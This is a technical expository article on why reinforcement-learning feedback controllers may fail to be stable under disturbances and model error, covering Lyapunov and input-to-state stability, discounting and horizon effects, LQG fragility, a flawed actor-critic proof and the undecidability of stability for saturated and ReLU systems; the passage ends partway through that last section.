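# Stability of Reinforcement-Learning Controllers under Uncertainty and Disturbances

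## Feedback loops, learned policies and the meaning of stability

Feedback control steers a physical system by repeatedly measuring it, computing an action from the measurement and applying that action. Control engineers call the system the plant. The policy is the rule that turns measurements into actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer finds this rule by trial and error instead of an engineer deriving it, and today the policy is usually a neural network. The plant and policy form a closed loop because each action changes the plant, which affects the next measurement and therefore the next action. Stability is a property of this loop. Roughly, the loop is stable if the plant returns to where it should be after a disturbance, and unstable if it keeps moving away.

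An inverted pendulum makes a convenient running picture. A rod of length l with a weight of mass m at its end stands upside down on a pivot, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque u. Two numbers make up the state x: the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. With g for gravity and b for friction, the plant obeys

m l² dω/dt = m g l sin θ − b ω + u.

A general plant has the dynamics dx/dt = f(x, u), or x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) when a digital controller acts at fixed time steps. Substituting the policy u = π(x) closes the loop.

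Training works on a reward. In the account that Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning for control*, give for control engineers, the learner observes the state at each step, takes an action and receives a number r that rates the immediate result. For the pendulum this might be minus the squared angle, less a small charge for torque. The aim is the policy with the largest expected return

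r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + …,

where the discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The learner needs no equations for the plant, only samples of states, actions and rewards. That is the great attraction of the method, and also the reason why stability does not come with it. Nothing in the procedure examines the loop as a dynamical system, and Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, note that RL lacks the guarantees of closed-loop stability that control-theoretic methods offer.

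In machine learning, "stability" also often refers to whether the training algorithm settles down. Buşoniu and colleagues warn against confusing this with closed-loop stability and reserve "convergence" for training. Convergence concerns the sequence of network weights, whereas closed-loop stability concerns the motion of the plant once the weights are in place. Neither implies the other, since training can converge to a policy that lets the pendulum fall, and a half-trained policy may balance it. In *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) use a controller structure that keeps the loop stable even if the optimiser stops early. They also warn that when a robot keeps learning while it runs, switching from one stabilising policy to another can itself destabilise the loop, so proving that each policy is stabilising does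 not prove that the loop stays stable across switches.

### Stability when the model is exact

An equilibrium is a state x at which f(x, π(x)) = 0 in continuous time, or f(x, π(x)) = x in discrete time. A loop that starts there stays there. Coordinates are usually shifted so that the equilibrium of interest, here the upright position at rest, lies at x = 0.

Asymptotic stability makes two demands. Trajectories (the paths of the state over time) that start near the equilibrium must remain near it, and they must eventually reach it. The first demand matters on its own, since a pendulum that makes three full turns before coming to rest upright does arrive in the end. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, an expository paper on disturbances in nonlinear control, puts both into one inequality:

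|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t).

Here β is zero when the starting deviation is zero, grows with that deviation, and shrinks to zero over time. For example, if β(s, t) = 3 s e^(−t), the deviation never exceeds three times its starting size and decays exponentially.

The inequality may hold only for some starting states. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the loop returns to its equilibrium, {x(0) : x(t) → 0 as t → ∞}. Suppose the pendulum's motor can deliver a torque of at most half of m g l. Gravity exerts a torque of m g l sin θ, which exceeds that limit beyond 30 degrees, so a pendulum released at rest 40 degrees from upright accelerates away from upright whatever the policy commands. If the policy can balance the rod but cannot swing it back up from below, that starting state is outside the region of attraction.

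Checking every trajectory is impossible, and the usual way round this is a Lyapunov function: a function V with V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and

dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

In discrete time the last condition becomes V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x). V measures a kind of distance from the equilibrium, and the loop always reduces it. One can check the condition state by state, without solving the equations of motion. If it holds throughout a bounded set {V ≤ c}, trajectories that start in that set stay there, and the whole set belongs to the region of attraction.

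For the pendulum with the simple policy u = −kθ − cω and no torque limit, a suitable function is

V = ½ m l² ω² + ½ k θ² − m g l (1 − cos θ).

V is positive away from the equilibrium whenever k > m g l, because 1 − cos θ never exceeds θ²/2. Differentiating V and substituting the equation of motion gives dV/dt = −(b + c) ω². This is zero whenever the rod is momentarily at rest, so the strict inequality fails at those instants. A standard additional argument completes the proof. Away from upright, the spring-like term kθ outweighs gravity, so the rod cannot stay at rest and V soon starts decreasing again.

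When a neural network replaces −kθ − cω, V is harder to guess from physical energy. Theorems guarantee that a stable loop has a Lyapunov function, but Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) point out in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* that these theorems generally don't show how to find it.

### Disturbances and model uncertainty

The pendulum proof used the plant's exact equation, and reality can depart from that equation in two ways. A disturbance is an outside signal that the policy does not choose. Model uncertainty is a difference between the real plant and the model. *React to Surprises* (2025), a paper on neural feedback control, represents disturbances with a term w(t) added to the next state, such as a push, and a term v(t) added to the measurement, such as sensor noise.

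A steady wind that exerts a small torque τ on the pendulum makes it lean by about τ/(k − m g l) but leaves the loop stable. A weight heavier than the model assumes can make the upright position unstable. Once m g l exceeds k, the slightest deviation makes the rod fall, even without wind.

| Kind | Example on the pendulum | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter error | The weight is 20% heavier than in the model | Wrong numbers in f |
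| Omitted dynamics | The rod bends, or the motor needs time to build up torque | State variables missing from f |
| Delay | The camera image arrives late | The action depends on an old state |
| Sensor noise | The angle reading jitters | The policy receives x + v |
| Persistent force | A steady wind | A constant or slowly varying w |
| Random force | Gusts | A w with a probability distribution |

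Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, separate uncertainty from disturbance in their equations. Their loop contains a linear plant, a neural network, an outside input d and an uncertain block, which can represent actuator saturation, delay or unmodelled dynamics. They require the block to output zero when its input is zero, so it can amplify or distort a motion, but only d can start one. They also note that the constant offsets (biases) in the network's layers can shift the equilibrium or eliminate it. They therefore compare pairs of trajectories instead of measuring the distance to a fixed point. This approach is related to contraction, in which all trajectories with the same inputs converge.

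A guarantee also depends on how one measures a disturbance's size. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) lists three descriptions for the perturbations in its measured data, which are also used for forces on a plant. A pointwise bound limits the signal at every instant, so it allows a steady wind. An energy bound limits the sum of the signal's squares over time, so it allows a single shove but not a wind that never stops. A stochastic description gives probabilities, and if the noise is Gaussian, no finite bound is certain to hold, so any guarantee has to be about averages or probabilities. Wei and colleagues use a pointwise bound that may vary with the state, |d(t, x)| ≤ ε(x). Such a bound can also cover some model error, since the difference between the true and assumed right-hand sides of the equation is itself a signal that depends on the state.

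Here, "general uncertainty and disturbances" means several of these kinds acting together, with no single assumed form. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, reports that robust versions of Lyapunov functions are available when the disturbance enters the equations affinely (as an added term, or multiplied by a known function of state and action). It describes the hardest case as uncertainty whose structure and extent are both unknown beforehand. The disturbances must still be limited, because no policy can hold the rod upright against a steady wind whose torque exceeds the motor's maximum. Robust stability therefore means stability for every plant in a stated set, and a claim of robust stability is useful only to the extent that the set is realistic.

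### Input-to-state stability and gain

Under a disturbance that never stops, the state generally cannot settle exactly at zero, and asymptotic stability is too much to ask. Input-to-state stability (ISS), as Sontag defines it, adds one term to the earlier inequality:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + σ(sup|d|).

The function σ increases from σ(0) = 0, and sup|d| is the largest size the disturbance reaches. Under this definition, the effect of the starting state fades, and what remains is no larger than an amount set by the worst disturbance. With d = 0, the definition reduces to asymptotic stability. *Input-to-State Stability of time-varying infinite-dimensional control systems* (2024) calls the function in the second term the gain because it describes how strongly the input influences the system.

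ISS has a matching Lyapunov condition, dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + ρ(|d|), where α and ρ are again increasing functions that start at zero and α grows without bound. V may rise while the state is small relative to the disturbance, but must fall once the state is large relative to it. Sontag reports a theorem that a loop is ISS exactly when such a V exists.

"Gain" often also means a single number. Saccani and colleagues say that a system has finite gain g if ‖output‖ ≤ g ‖input‖ for every admissible input. The double bars denote a signal's size over its whole duration, for instance the square root of its total energy. A system with a gain of 5 amplifies its input at most fivefold. The small-gain theorem uses the fact that gains multiply around a loop.

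Wei and colleagues prove uniform ultimate boundedness, which is slightly weaker than ISS. It means that there are radii b and c such that any trajectory starting at a distance a < c from the equilibrium comes within b of it after some time T, which depends only on a and b, and then stays there. The bound b is set for the worst disturbance allowed and, unlike the ISS bound, need not shrink when the actual disturbance is smaller. When there is no disturbance, their conditions can be tightened to give asymptotic stability.

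### Why nominal stability is not enough

Nominal stability is stability with an exact model and no disturbance. In a linear loop it brings tolerance of disturbances with it. Take x(t+1) = F x(t) + d(t) with |F| < 1. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

x(t) = Fᵗ x(0) + d(t−1) + F d(t−2) + … + Fᵗ⁻¹ d(0),

and summing the geometric series gives

|x(t)| ≤ |F|ᵗ |x(0)| + sup|d| / (1 − |F|).

The first term vanishes and the deviation settles within sup|d|/(1 − |F|). For F = 0.9 that is ten times the largest disturbance, and a constant disturbance produces a deviation of that size. The same bound holds when x has several components, with F a matrix and |F| its norm. This is ISS with a gain proportional to the disturbance. The guarantee covers only d. If the true F is 1.01 instead of 0.9, the state grows without limit.

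Nonlinear loops can lose even the protection against d. Sontag gives the example

dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1) d.

For d = 0 the solution is x(0) e^(−t), which decays exponentially to zero from every starting state. For constant d = 1 the right side becomes x² − x + 1 = (x − ½)² + ¾, which is never below ¾. The state therefore always increases, and the squared term makes it reach infinity in finite time. Integrating the equation shows that this takes about 2.4 time units from x = 0 and less than 3.7 from any starting state.

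Smaller disturbances can also make the state diverge. With d = 0.4, the right side is zero at x = 0.5 and x = 2. Trajectories that start below 2 settle at 0.5, a tolerable offset, while those that start above 2 grow without bound. The region of attraction, which was the whole line without the disturbance, now includes only points below 2. The state can diverge even if the disturbance decays to zero. With d(t) = 1/√(2t+2) and x(0) = √2, for example, the solution is x(t) = √(2t+2), which grows without bound.

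One might suspect the example of being contrived, but it comes out of a textbook design. The plant is dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)u, and the obvious policy, u = −2x/(x² + 1), cancels the nonlinearity and leaves dx/dt = −x. Any error d in the action, however, enters multiplied by x² + 1. Sontag changes the policy to u = −2x/(x² + 1) − x, after which the loop with the error included is

dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1) d.

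For large x the cubic term outgrows the disturbance term. With d = 1, the value that sent every trajectory of the first loop to infinity, this loop settles at about x = 0.57 from any starting state. Both policies are nominally stable, and a Lyapunov proof with d = 0 would succeed for either. A neural network policy generally makes the loop nonlinear even when the plant is linear, so a learned controller with a nominal certificate may diverge under a disturbance like the first loop or stay bounded like the second.

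### The gap in the evidence

A certificate is a mathematical object, such as a Lyapunov function, whose checked properties prove a guarantee. Certificates for learned policies still mostly cover nominal stability. In 2018 Buşoniu and colleagues considered the stability of RL largely an open question. Despite later progress, Wei and colleagues write in 2026 that the robustness of neural Lyapunov functions and controllers to outside disturbances "remains largely unexplored", citing four earlier studies that assume exact dynamics and no disturbance. The open problems Kushwaha and Biron list include whether a certificate stays valid when a network only approximates it, or when the plant visits states unlike those in training. There are exceptions, each with restrictions. Wei and colleagues allow additive disturbances with a known bound, but their policy receives the state without noise or delay.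 Wang and colleagues allow delay and omitted dynamics as well as an outside input, but their plant is linear. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, treat nonlinear plants under both disturbance and uncertainty. They describe uncertainty beyond unknown parameters by quadratic constraints, which are inequalities that stand in for its exact equations.

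## Why maximising reward does not secure stability

In one setting, optimal control does bring stability with it. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and the cost of one step, ℓ(x, u), is just the reward with its sign changed. Suppose that ℓ is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium and that future costs count as much as present ones. The value function V(x) is the smallest total cost that any policy can achieve from state x. An optimal policy pays ℓ now and V(x(t+1)) over the rest of the trajectory, so

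V(x(t+1)) = V(x(t)) − ℓ.

The value function V falls at every step by exactly that step's cost. If some policy can reach the equilibrium at finite cost, V is a Lyapunov function, so the designer doesn't need to search for one separately.

The argument holds only if the optimum is exact, the horizon is infinite, the full state is measured, there is no discounting, and the cost penalises every departure from the equilibrium. Reinforcement learning usually violates several of these conditions. Even when they all hold, they guarantee only nominal stability.

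### What the discount factor changes

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a cost 500 steps ahead has a weight of γ⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The value function now satisfies V(x(t)) = ℓ + γ V(x(t+1)), which rearranges to

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) = [(1 − γ) V(x(t)) − ℓ] / γ.

V, the total discounted cost from the current step onward, falls only if the current step's cost exceeds (1 − γ)V. A policy that delays its costs can fail this condition at every step. Only γᵗ V(x(t)) is guaranteed to fall, and it can do so while V grows.

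A finite discounted cost, or a finite value estimate from a learning algorithm, does not show that the plant settles, even when the plant is linear and the cost quadratic. Under a linear policy, the closed loop is then x(t+1) = F x(t), where F is a matrix. De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discounted LQR* that the discounted value function V is a Lyapunov function for a different loop, x(t+1) = √γ F x(t), where γ is the discount factor and every step shrinks the state by an extra factor √γ. A lemma in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a linear policy has finite discounted cost exactly when √γ F is stable. With γ = 0.99, the state can therefore grow by almost 0.5% per step, or about 150-fold in a thousand steps, while the cost remains finite.

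### An unstable optimum

Whether the optimal policy itself can be unstable is a separate matter. Postoyan, Buşoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, give an example with a single state. The plant is

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t),

which doubles its state at every step if left alone, and the cost is x² + u². The optimal value function has the form V(x) = p x². Write q = γp. Minimising x² + u² + q(2x + u)² over u gives the policy u = −2q x/(1 + q), and the closed loop becomes x(t+1) = F x(t) with

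F = 2/(1 + q).

Substituting the policy into the equation for V shows that q is the positive root of q² + (1 − 5γ)q − γ = 0. The loop is stable when q exceeds 1. Setting q = 1 gives γ = 1/3, so for any smaller discount factor the optimal policy lets the state grow without limit.

A disturbance d added to the plant can cause a deviation of up to sup|d|/(1 − F), by the geometric series of the previous section. If the plant's true coefficient is a instead of 2, the multiplier becomes F + (a − 2), so the loop stays stable only if a is below 3 − F.

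| γ | Optimal policy | F | Amplification 1/(1 − F) | Loop unstable once the coefficient reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.92x | 1.08 | unbounded | 1.92 (already exceeded) |
| 0.4 | −1.13x | 0.87 | 7.5 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | −1.28x | 0.72 | 3.6 | 2.28 |
| 0.99 | −1.61x | 0.39 | 1.6 | 2.61 |

At γ = 0.4 the loop is nominally stable, but a 7% upward error in the coefficient makes it unstable. At γ = 0.99 the policy tolerates an upward error of about 30%. Downward errors do less harm, since the coefficient can fall by 1 + F before the loop begins to oscillate with growing amplitude. The quantity 1 − F determines both the upward tolerance and the amplification, so heavier discounting reduces robustness well before it makes the nominal loop unstable.

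The difference in cost between a stable and an unstable policy can be tiny. For γ = 0.3, the optimal policy costs 2.84 x(0)², and the state grows by 8% per step. The stable policy u = −1.01x (F = 0.99) costs 2.86 x(0)². A learner that estimates returns from noisy samples would have trouble distinguishing the two policies, and if it could, it would choose the unstable one.

In this example F can be computed directly, but for a learned value function and a complicated plant it helps to have a test that doesn't need the closed loop in explicit form. Postoyan and colleagues provide one based on matrix inequalities. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) report in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* that on this example the test proves stability only for γ above 0.809. A short estimate gives the same number. The change in V over a step equals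 (1 − γ)V(x(t+1)) − ℓ. The discounted value cannot exceed the undiscounted one, which is 4.24x², and V(x(t+1)) is at most V(x(t))/γ. Counting only the x² part of ℓ, V falls when (1 − γ) · 4.24/γ < 1, that is, when γ > 0.809. Each of these bounds is loose, so the estimate doesn't prove stability for γ between 1/3 and 0.809, even though the loop is stable there. Long and colleagues lower the bound to 0.62 by using a function that only has to fall on average over two steps.

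### More states, nonlinear plants and noise

With one state, raising γ always helps stability. De Brusse and colleagues show that with two states it can destabilise the loop. Their example plant is stable without control, and it stays stable at γ = 0 because the optimal policy does nothing. Between γ = 0.02 and γ = 0.12 the optimal policy makes the loop unstable, and above 0.12 stability returns. An earlier test based on the value function certifies stability only from γ = 0.97 upwards, while the relaxed test that de Brusse and colleagues derive does so from 0.30. They recover the exact range by adding to the value function a quadratic term that may be negative in some directions.

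They also give three methods for repairing unstable optima. The first finds the stabilising gain closest to the optimal one, and in the example it adds less than 0.1% to the cost. The second minimises a guaranteed bound on the cost from a given starting state, and comes out up to 30% above the optimum. The third starts from a stabilising policy and improves it iteratively, taking only part of the standard update each time so that the loop stays stable. The first method may leave too little margin, because a gain chosen for its closeness to an unstable one tends to lie at the edge of stability. The gain in u = −1.01x above is an example: it amplifies a constant disturbance a hundredfold and fails if the coefficient is off by 0.5%. All three methods also rely on the exact plant matrices.

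For nonlinear plants, Postoyan and colleagues prove a weaker property, semiglobal practical stability. For any bounded set of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the target, the optimal policy brings every trajectory from the set into the neighbourhood and keeps it there, provided γ is close enough to 1. The required γ depends on both the set and the neighbourhood, and a fixed γ may give neither exact convergence nor stability from distant starting states. The theorem assumes that the inputs can steer the plant at bounded cost and that a growing state eventually raises the cost. An earlier conference paper, *Stability of infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost*, adds conditions under which the value function is continuous, which gives some robustness to small perturbations. Such a result establishes only that a tolerable perturbation size exists, so it is little help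 to an engineer who needs to know whether 20% extra weight is too much.

Random disturbances weaken the conclusion further. Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, prove recurrence, which means roughly that the state may leave a region around the target but keeps returning to it. Under additional continuity assumptions, recurrence still holds after small changes to the control loop. For linear plants, *Stability Analysis of Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) covers additive noise combined with noise that multiplies the state, which acts like a randomly fluctuating parameter. It gives conditions for the mean square of the state to remain bounded, including some that apply to every γ close enough to 1 and tighter ones for a particular γ. These theorems apply to the exact optimum, which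 a trained network only approximates.

### Short horizons and rewards that miss the instability

A finite horizon can cause instability, just as discounting can. Take the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) again, without discounting, and let the controller at each step minimise the cost over the next N steps, apply the first action and then plan again. For N = 1 the controller applies no input, because the action affects only a state outside the horizon, so the multiplier F is 2. For N = 2, 3 and 4, F is 1, 0.5 and 0.4, so stability requires at least three steps. With γ = 0.4, the three-step controller has F = 1.08 and stability requires a fourth step. Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-Horizon Discounted Optimal Control*, prove a general version for nonlinear plants, where stability depends jointly on the discount factor and horizon length. The horizon in their analysis also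 represents the number of rounds of value iteration, a basic RL method that refines its value estimate in each round, so stopping the computation early can have the same effect as using too short a horizon. *Stability analysis of discrete-time finite-horizon discounted optimal control*, which studies the same kind of controller, notes that the literature on such methods mostly deals with optimality and "largely ignores stability".

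Training episodes impose another kind of horizon. If every episode ends after 200 steps, a state that grows by 0.5% per step will not have tripled by the end. This growth will hardly affect the return, and the training data do not cover what happens later.

The reward may also fail to penalise instability. If the cost for the doubling plant is u² alone, the optimal policy is u = 0 for every discount factor, including γ = 1, and the state doubles forever at zero cost. The usual theorems exclude this case by assuming detectability, which means that any motion that does not die out must eventually add to the cost. Practical rewards often do not meet this condition. If the pendulum's reward penalises only speed and torque, a rod hanging motionless from its pivot gets a perfect score. Another common reward gives one point for each step on which the rod stays within, say, 12 degrees of upright.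 A policy that swings the rod between −11 and +11 degrees indefinitely then scores as much as one that holds it still, and so does a policy under which the swing widens slowly enough to reach 12 degrees only after the episode has ended.

### Optimal control from noisy, partial measurements

Suppose now that the cost is well chosen and undiscounted, the horizon is infinite and the optimum is computed exactly, but the policy receives only noisy measurements of part of the state. If the plant is linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian, this is the LQG problem, and its optimal policy has a closed form. A Kalman filter estimates the state by running a model of the plant alongside the real one and correcting it with each measurement. A linear rule turns the estimate into an action, and the resulting loop is nominally stable.

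A controller that is optimal for its model may tolerate very little error in that model. Engineers express this tolerance as a margin, such as the range of factors by which the actuator's real strength may differ from the assumed one without making the system unstable. In continuous time, an optimal linear-quadratic policy that measures the full state exactly tolerates any factor above one half. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no margin is guaranteed when a filter has to estimate the state.

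The proof is a counterexample with two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,  dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w,  y = x₁ + v.

The policy sees only y. The noise v has intensity 1, w has intensity s, and the cost is s(x₁ + x₂)² + u². (Doyle lets the two values of s differ; making them equal shortens the formulas.) The factor m is the actuator's real strength, while the filter assumes m = 1. Stability requires every coefficient of the loop's characteristic polynomial to be positive, and the last one is

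1 + (1 − m) d², where d = 2 + √(4 + s).

The loop is therefore unstable when m exceeds 1 + 1/d². For s = 1, an actuator 6% too strong is enough to destabilise it. For s = 10,000, 0.01% is enough, and raising s further makes the margin arbitrarily small. No value of s gives a margin above 6.25%. A large s means a light penalty on control action and a filter designed for strong disturbances. Designers of the time regarded both as ways to make a loop less sensitive. Doyle adds that plants that are stable on their own can show the same fragility.

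The result does not mean that every optimal controller is fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that any given LQG loop tolerates some mismatch between model and plant, by an amount computed from that loop. But no single margin holds for all LQG loops, so Doyle advised testing the margins of each design separately. His advice applies to learned policies as well. If a recurrent network trained on this problem came arbitrarily close to the optimum, it would be nearly as fragile. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) examines RL controllers on a discrete-time version of the problem, in which the optimal loop becomes unstable when the gain rises by 0.07%.

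Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, connect this fragility to the amount of data a learner needs. In their example, the plant's actuator strength is unknown, and one number σ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. They prove a lower bound on the excess cost (the cost above the optimum) for any algorithm that turns N recorded trajectories into a stabilising linear controller, once N is large enough. In this example the bound scales as 1/(N σ^(3/2)), so reducing σ by a factor of 100 raises the data requirement a thousandfold, although the optimal cost approaches a constant. Learning gets harder as the sensors improve and the control penalty falls, because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive and leaves the loop almost unstable. The bound still holds when the policy receives a stack of past measurements, a common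 remedy in RL.

The margins guaranteed under full state measurement apply only in continuous time, whereas digital controllers and RL operate in discrete time. Lee and colleagues also give a discrete-time example in which the whole state is measured but the upper gain margin is below 2√σ, or 2% for σ = 0.0001. Designing the filter for more noise than is present can restore robustness, but it increases the value of the cost function under the exact model. Optimality and robustness conflict in these examples, and maximising a reward computed only on the nominal plant will favour optimality.

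### A stability proof that fails

A popular line of work adds a correction to actor-critic learning to try to guarantee the robustness that the optimum may not provide. In actor-critic learning, one network, the critic, approximates the value function V, and another, the actor, approximates the optimal policy. Because the actor's errors could destabilise the loop, the method adds a "robustifying term" to the action and uses V as part of a Lyapunov function. *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin, 2021) examines a 2015 proof of this type by Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha, and cites seven later papers inspired by that proof.

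The plant is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, with no discounting. Let e be the actor's error and take a single action for simplicity. The robustifying term is −K|x|²/(A + |x|²), with positive constants K and A. Differentiating V along the trajectory gives

dV/dt = −ℓ + (∇V · g) e − (∇V · g) K|x|²/(A + |x|²).

The first term is the cost under the optimal policy and lowers V. The second can have either sign. The proof needs the third to be negative and large enough to outweigh the second, and it replaces ∇V · g in the third term with a positive bound. That step is invalid because the sign of ∇V · g, which determines whether a positive action raises or lowers V, changes from state to state. On the pendulum, a clockwise torque helps when the rod leans one way and hurts when it leans the other, but the robustifying term always pushes in the same direction. The idea came from adaptive control, but without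 two safeguards used there: the corresponding term, −Kx, reverses with the state, and the method keeps the estimate of g away from zero.

Osinenko and colleagues then construct a plant on which the term does harm even though the actor is perfect. For g = 1 it is

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ + u,

with cost x₂² + u². The value function is V = x₁² + x₂² and the optimal policy is u = −x₂, which turns the plant into a damped oscillator that comes to rest from every starting state. With the robustifying term added,

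dV/dt = −2x₂² − 2x₂ K|x|²/(A + |x|²),

and the second part is positive whenever x₂ is negative. For A = 1, K = 3 and x₁ = 0, V rises for all x₂ between −2.62 and −0.38, and a larger K widens the interval.

A rising V refutes the proof but does not show that the loop is unstable, because another Lyapunov function might work. In this case, no Lyapunov function can work for all starting states. Setting both derivatives to zero for A = 1 and K = 3 gives two new equilibria, at x₁ = −0.38 and x₁ = −2.62 with x₂ = 0, and linearising the loop shows that the second is stable. Trajectories that start near it converge to it instead of the origin. The term meant to guarantee stability has therefore shrunk the origin's region of attraction from the whole plane to part of it.

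Giving the term the sign of ∇V · g would make its contribution negative. However, the controller has only the critic's estimate of ∇V, and the action has no effect wherever g vanishes. A known bound on the actor's error would also help, because −ℓ could then offset part of it, but Osinenko and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance how well a chosen network can approximate the optimal policy. They see no simple fix, and they note that a strong correction, even a valid one, would interfere with the actor's learning.

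The critic's half of the proof contains a milder error. The critic adjusts its weights until its estimate satisfies the optimality equation along the observed data. The true value function satisfies that equation only when the action is optimal, but the 2015 proof assumed that it does so for any action the controller applies. The critic's accuracy therefore depends on the quality of the policy, and the robustifying term generally reduces that accuracy.

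Osinenko and colleagues prove a bound on the mean-square error of the critic's weights for plants with random disturbances, and conclude from it that the error eventually stays within a fixed limit. The theorem requires data varied enough to determine the weights, and costs and dynamics that satisfy growth conditions. It also assumes that the average fourth power of the state's size stays bounded for all time, so something other than the critic must already keep the loop stable.

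## Why no algorithm can decide stability in every case

Training does not guarantee stability, so engineers have to check each policy afterwards. Ideally, a program would take the plant's equations and the network's weights and always stop with a correct answer about whether the loop is stable. Such a test exists for linear loops, since x(t+1) = F x(t) is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix F has magnitude below one. No such program can exist for neural-network policies, even if the plant is linear and the network has a single hidden layer.

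### Undecidable and NP-hard problems

A yes-or-no question about an infinite class of cases is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Running the program can confirm that it stops, but a program that is still running after a year may stop later or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer the question for all programs. Later undecidability proofs usually rely on a reduction, a procedure that translates every case of a known undecidable problem into a case of the new one. An algorithm for the new problem would then solve the old one too, which is impossible.

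NP-hardness is a milder obstacle than undecidability. An NP-hard problem may have an algorithm, but probably not a fast one, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check fast. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, use Sudoku as an example, since finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, for which nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still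 open in early December 2026. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but undecidability does not depend on it.

### Saturated linear systems

The function sat leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips anything outside to the nearer limit. Applied to each component of a vector, it defines the saturated linear system

x(t+1) = sat(D x(t)),

where D is a square matrix of rational numbers. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (2001), proved that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for all such systems. "Global" means that the region of attraction is the whole state space.

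The word matters, as an example with two states shows:

x₁(t+1) = sat(3x₁ − 1.8x₂),  x₂(t+1) = sat(3.5x₁ − 2x₂).

Near the origin nothing saturates, and the eigenvalues of D have magnitude 0.55, so small deviations die out. But D maps the state (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.5), which sat clips back to (1, 1), so the state stays there forever. The eigenvalue test decides local stability for every saturated linear system, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether some distant starting state fails to reach the origin.

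The proof constructs a plant whose dynamics simulate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that has finitely many internal states and reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. Blondel and colleagues store the tape in the digits of two numbers, one for each side of the reading position. Moving the tape by one square shifts the digits, which amounts to multiplying one number by a constant and dividing the other by it. Each step of the machine is therefore simple arithmetic on the plant's state.

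This encoding alone proves only that no algorithm can decide whether one given starting state leads to the origin. Stability concerns all starting states, including those that correspond to no sensible computation. Blondel and colleagues therefore use Hooper's 1966 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every combination of internal state and tape contents. They add a switch variable, which stays at 1 only while the other variables encode a machine that is still running. If the machine halts or the state encodes no valid machine, the switch falls to zero and sets all the other variables to zero. Some trajectory therefore avoids the origin exactly when the machine can run forever.

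A program can confirm the stability of every stable system. It first tests the eigenvalues of D, then computes the set of states that the box [−1, 1]ⁿ turns into after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when this set lies strictly inside the box. From then on nothing saturates, and the linear dynamics carry every state to the origin. The program never stops for an unstable system, and no second program can confirm instability in every case, because running the two side by side would decide stability. Searching for states that repeat, like (1, 1) above, does not detect every unstable system. Blondel and colleagues show that some have no repeating trajectory apart from the origin.

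An engineer also cannot compute from a system's dimension n alone how long a simulation must run. For infinitely many n, there is a stable system in which every trajectory reaches exactly zero, but some trajectories take more than 2ⁿ steps. The same is true if 2ⁿ is replaced by any computable function of n.

### Korda's reduction to ReLU networks

A ReLU neuron outputs max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, carried the theorem over to ReLU policies with one identity:

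sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

When z is below −1, both ReLU terms are zero and the result is −1. Between −1 and 1, only the first term is active and the result is (z + 1) − 1 = z. Above 1, both are active and the result is (z + 1) − (z − 1) − 1 = 1.

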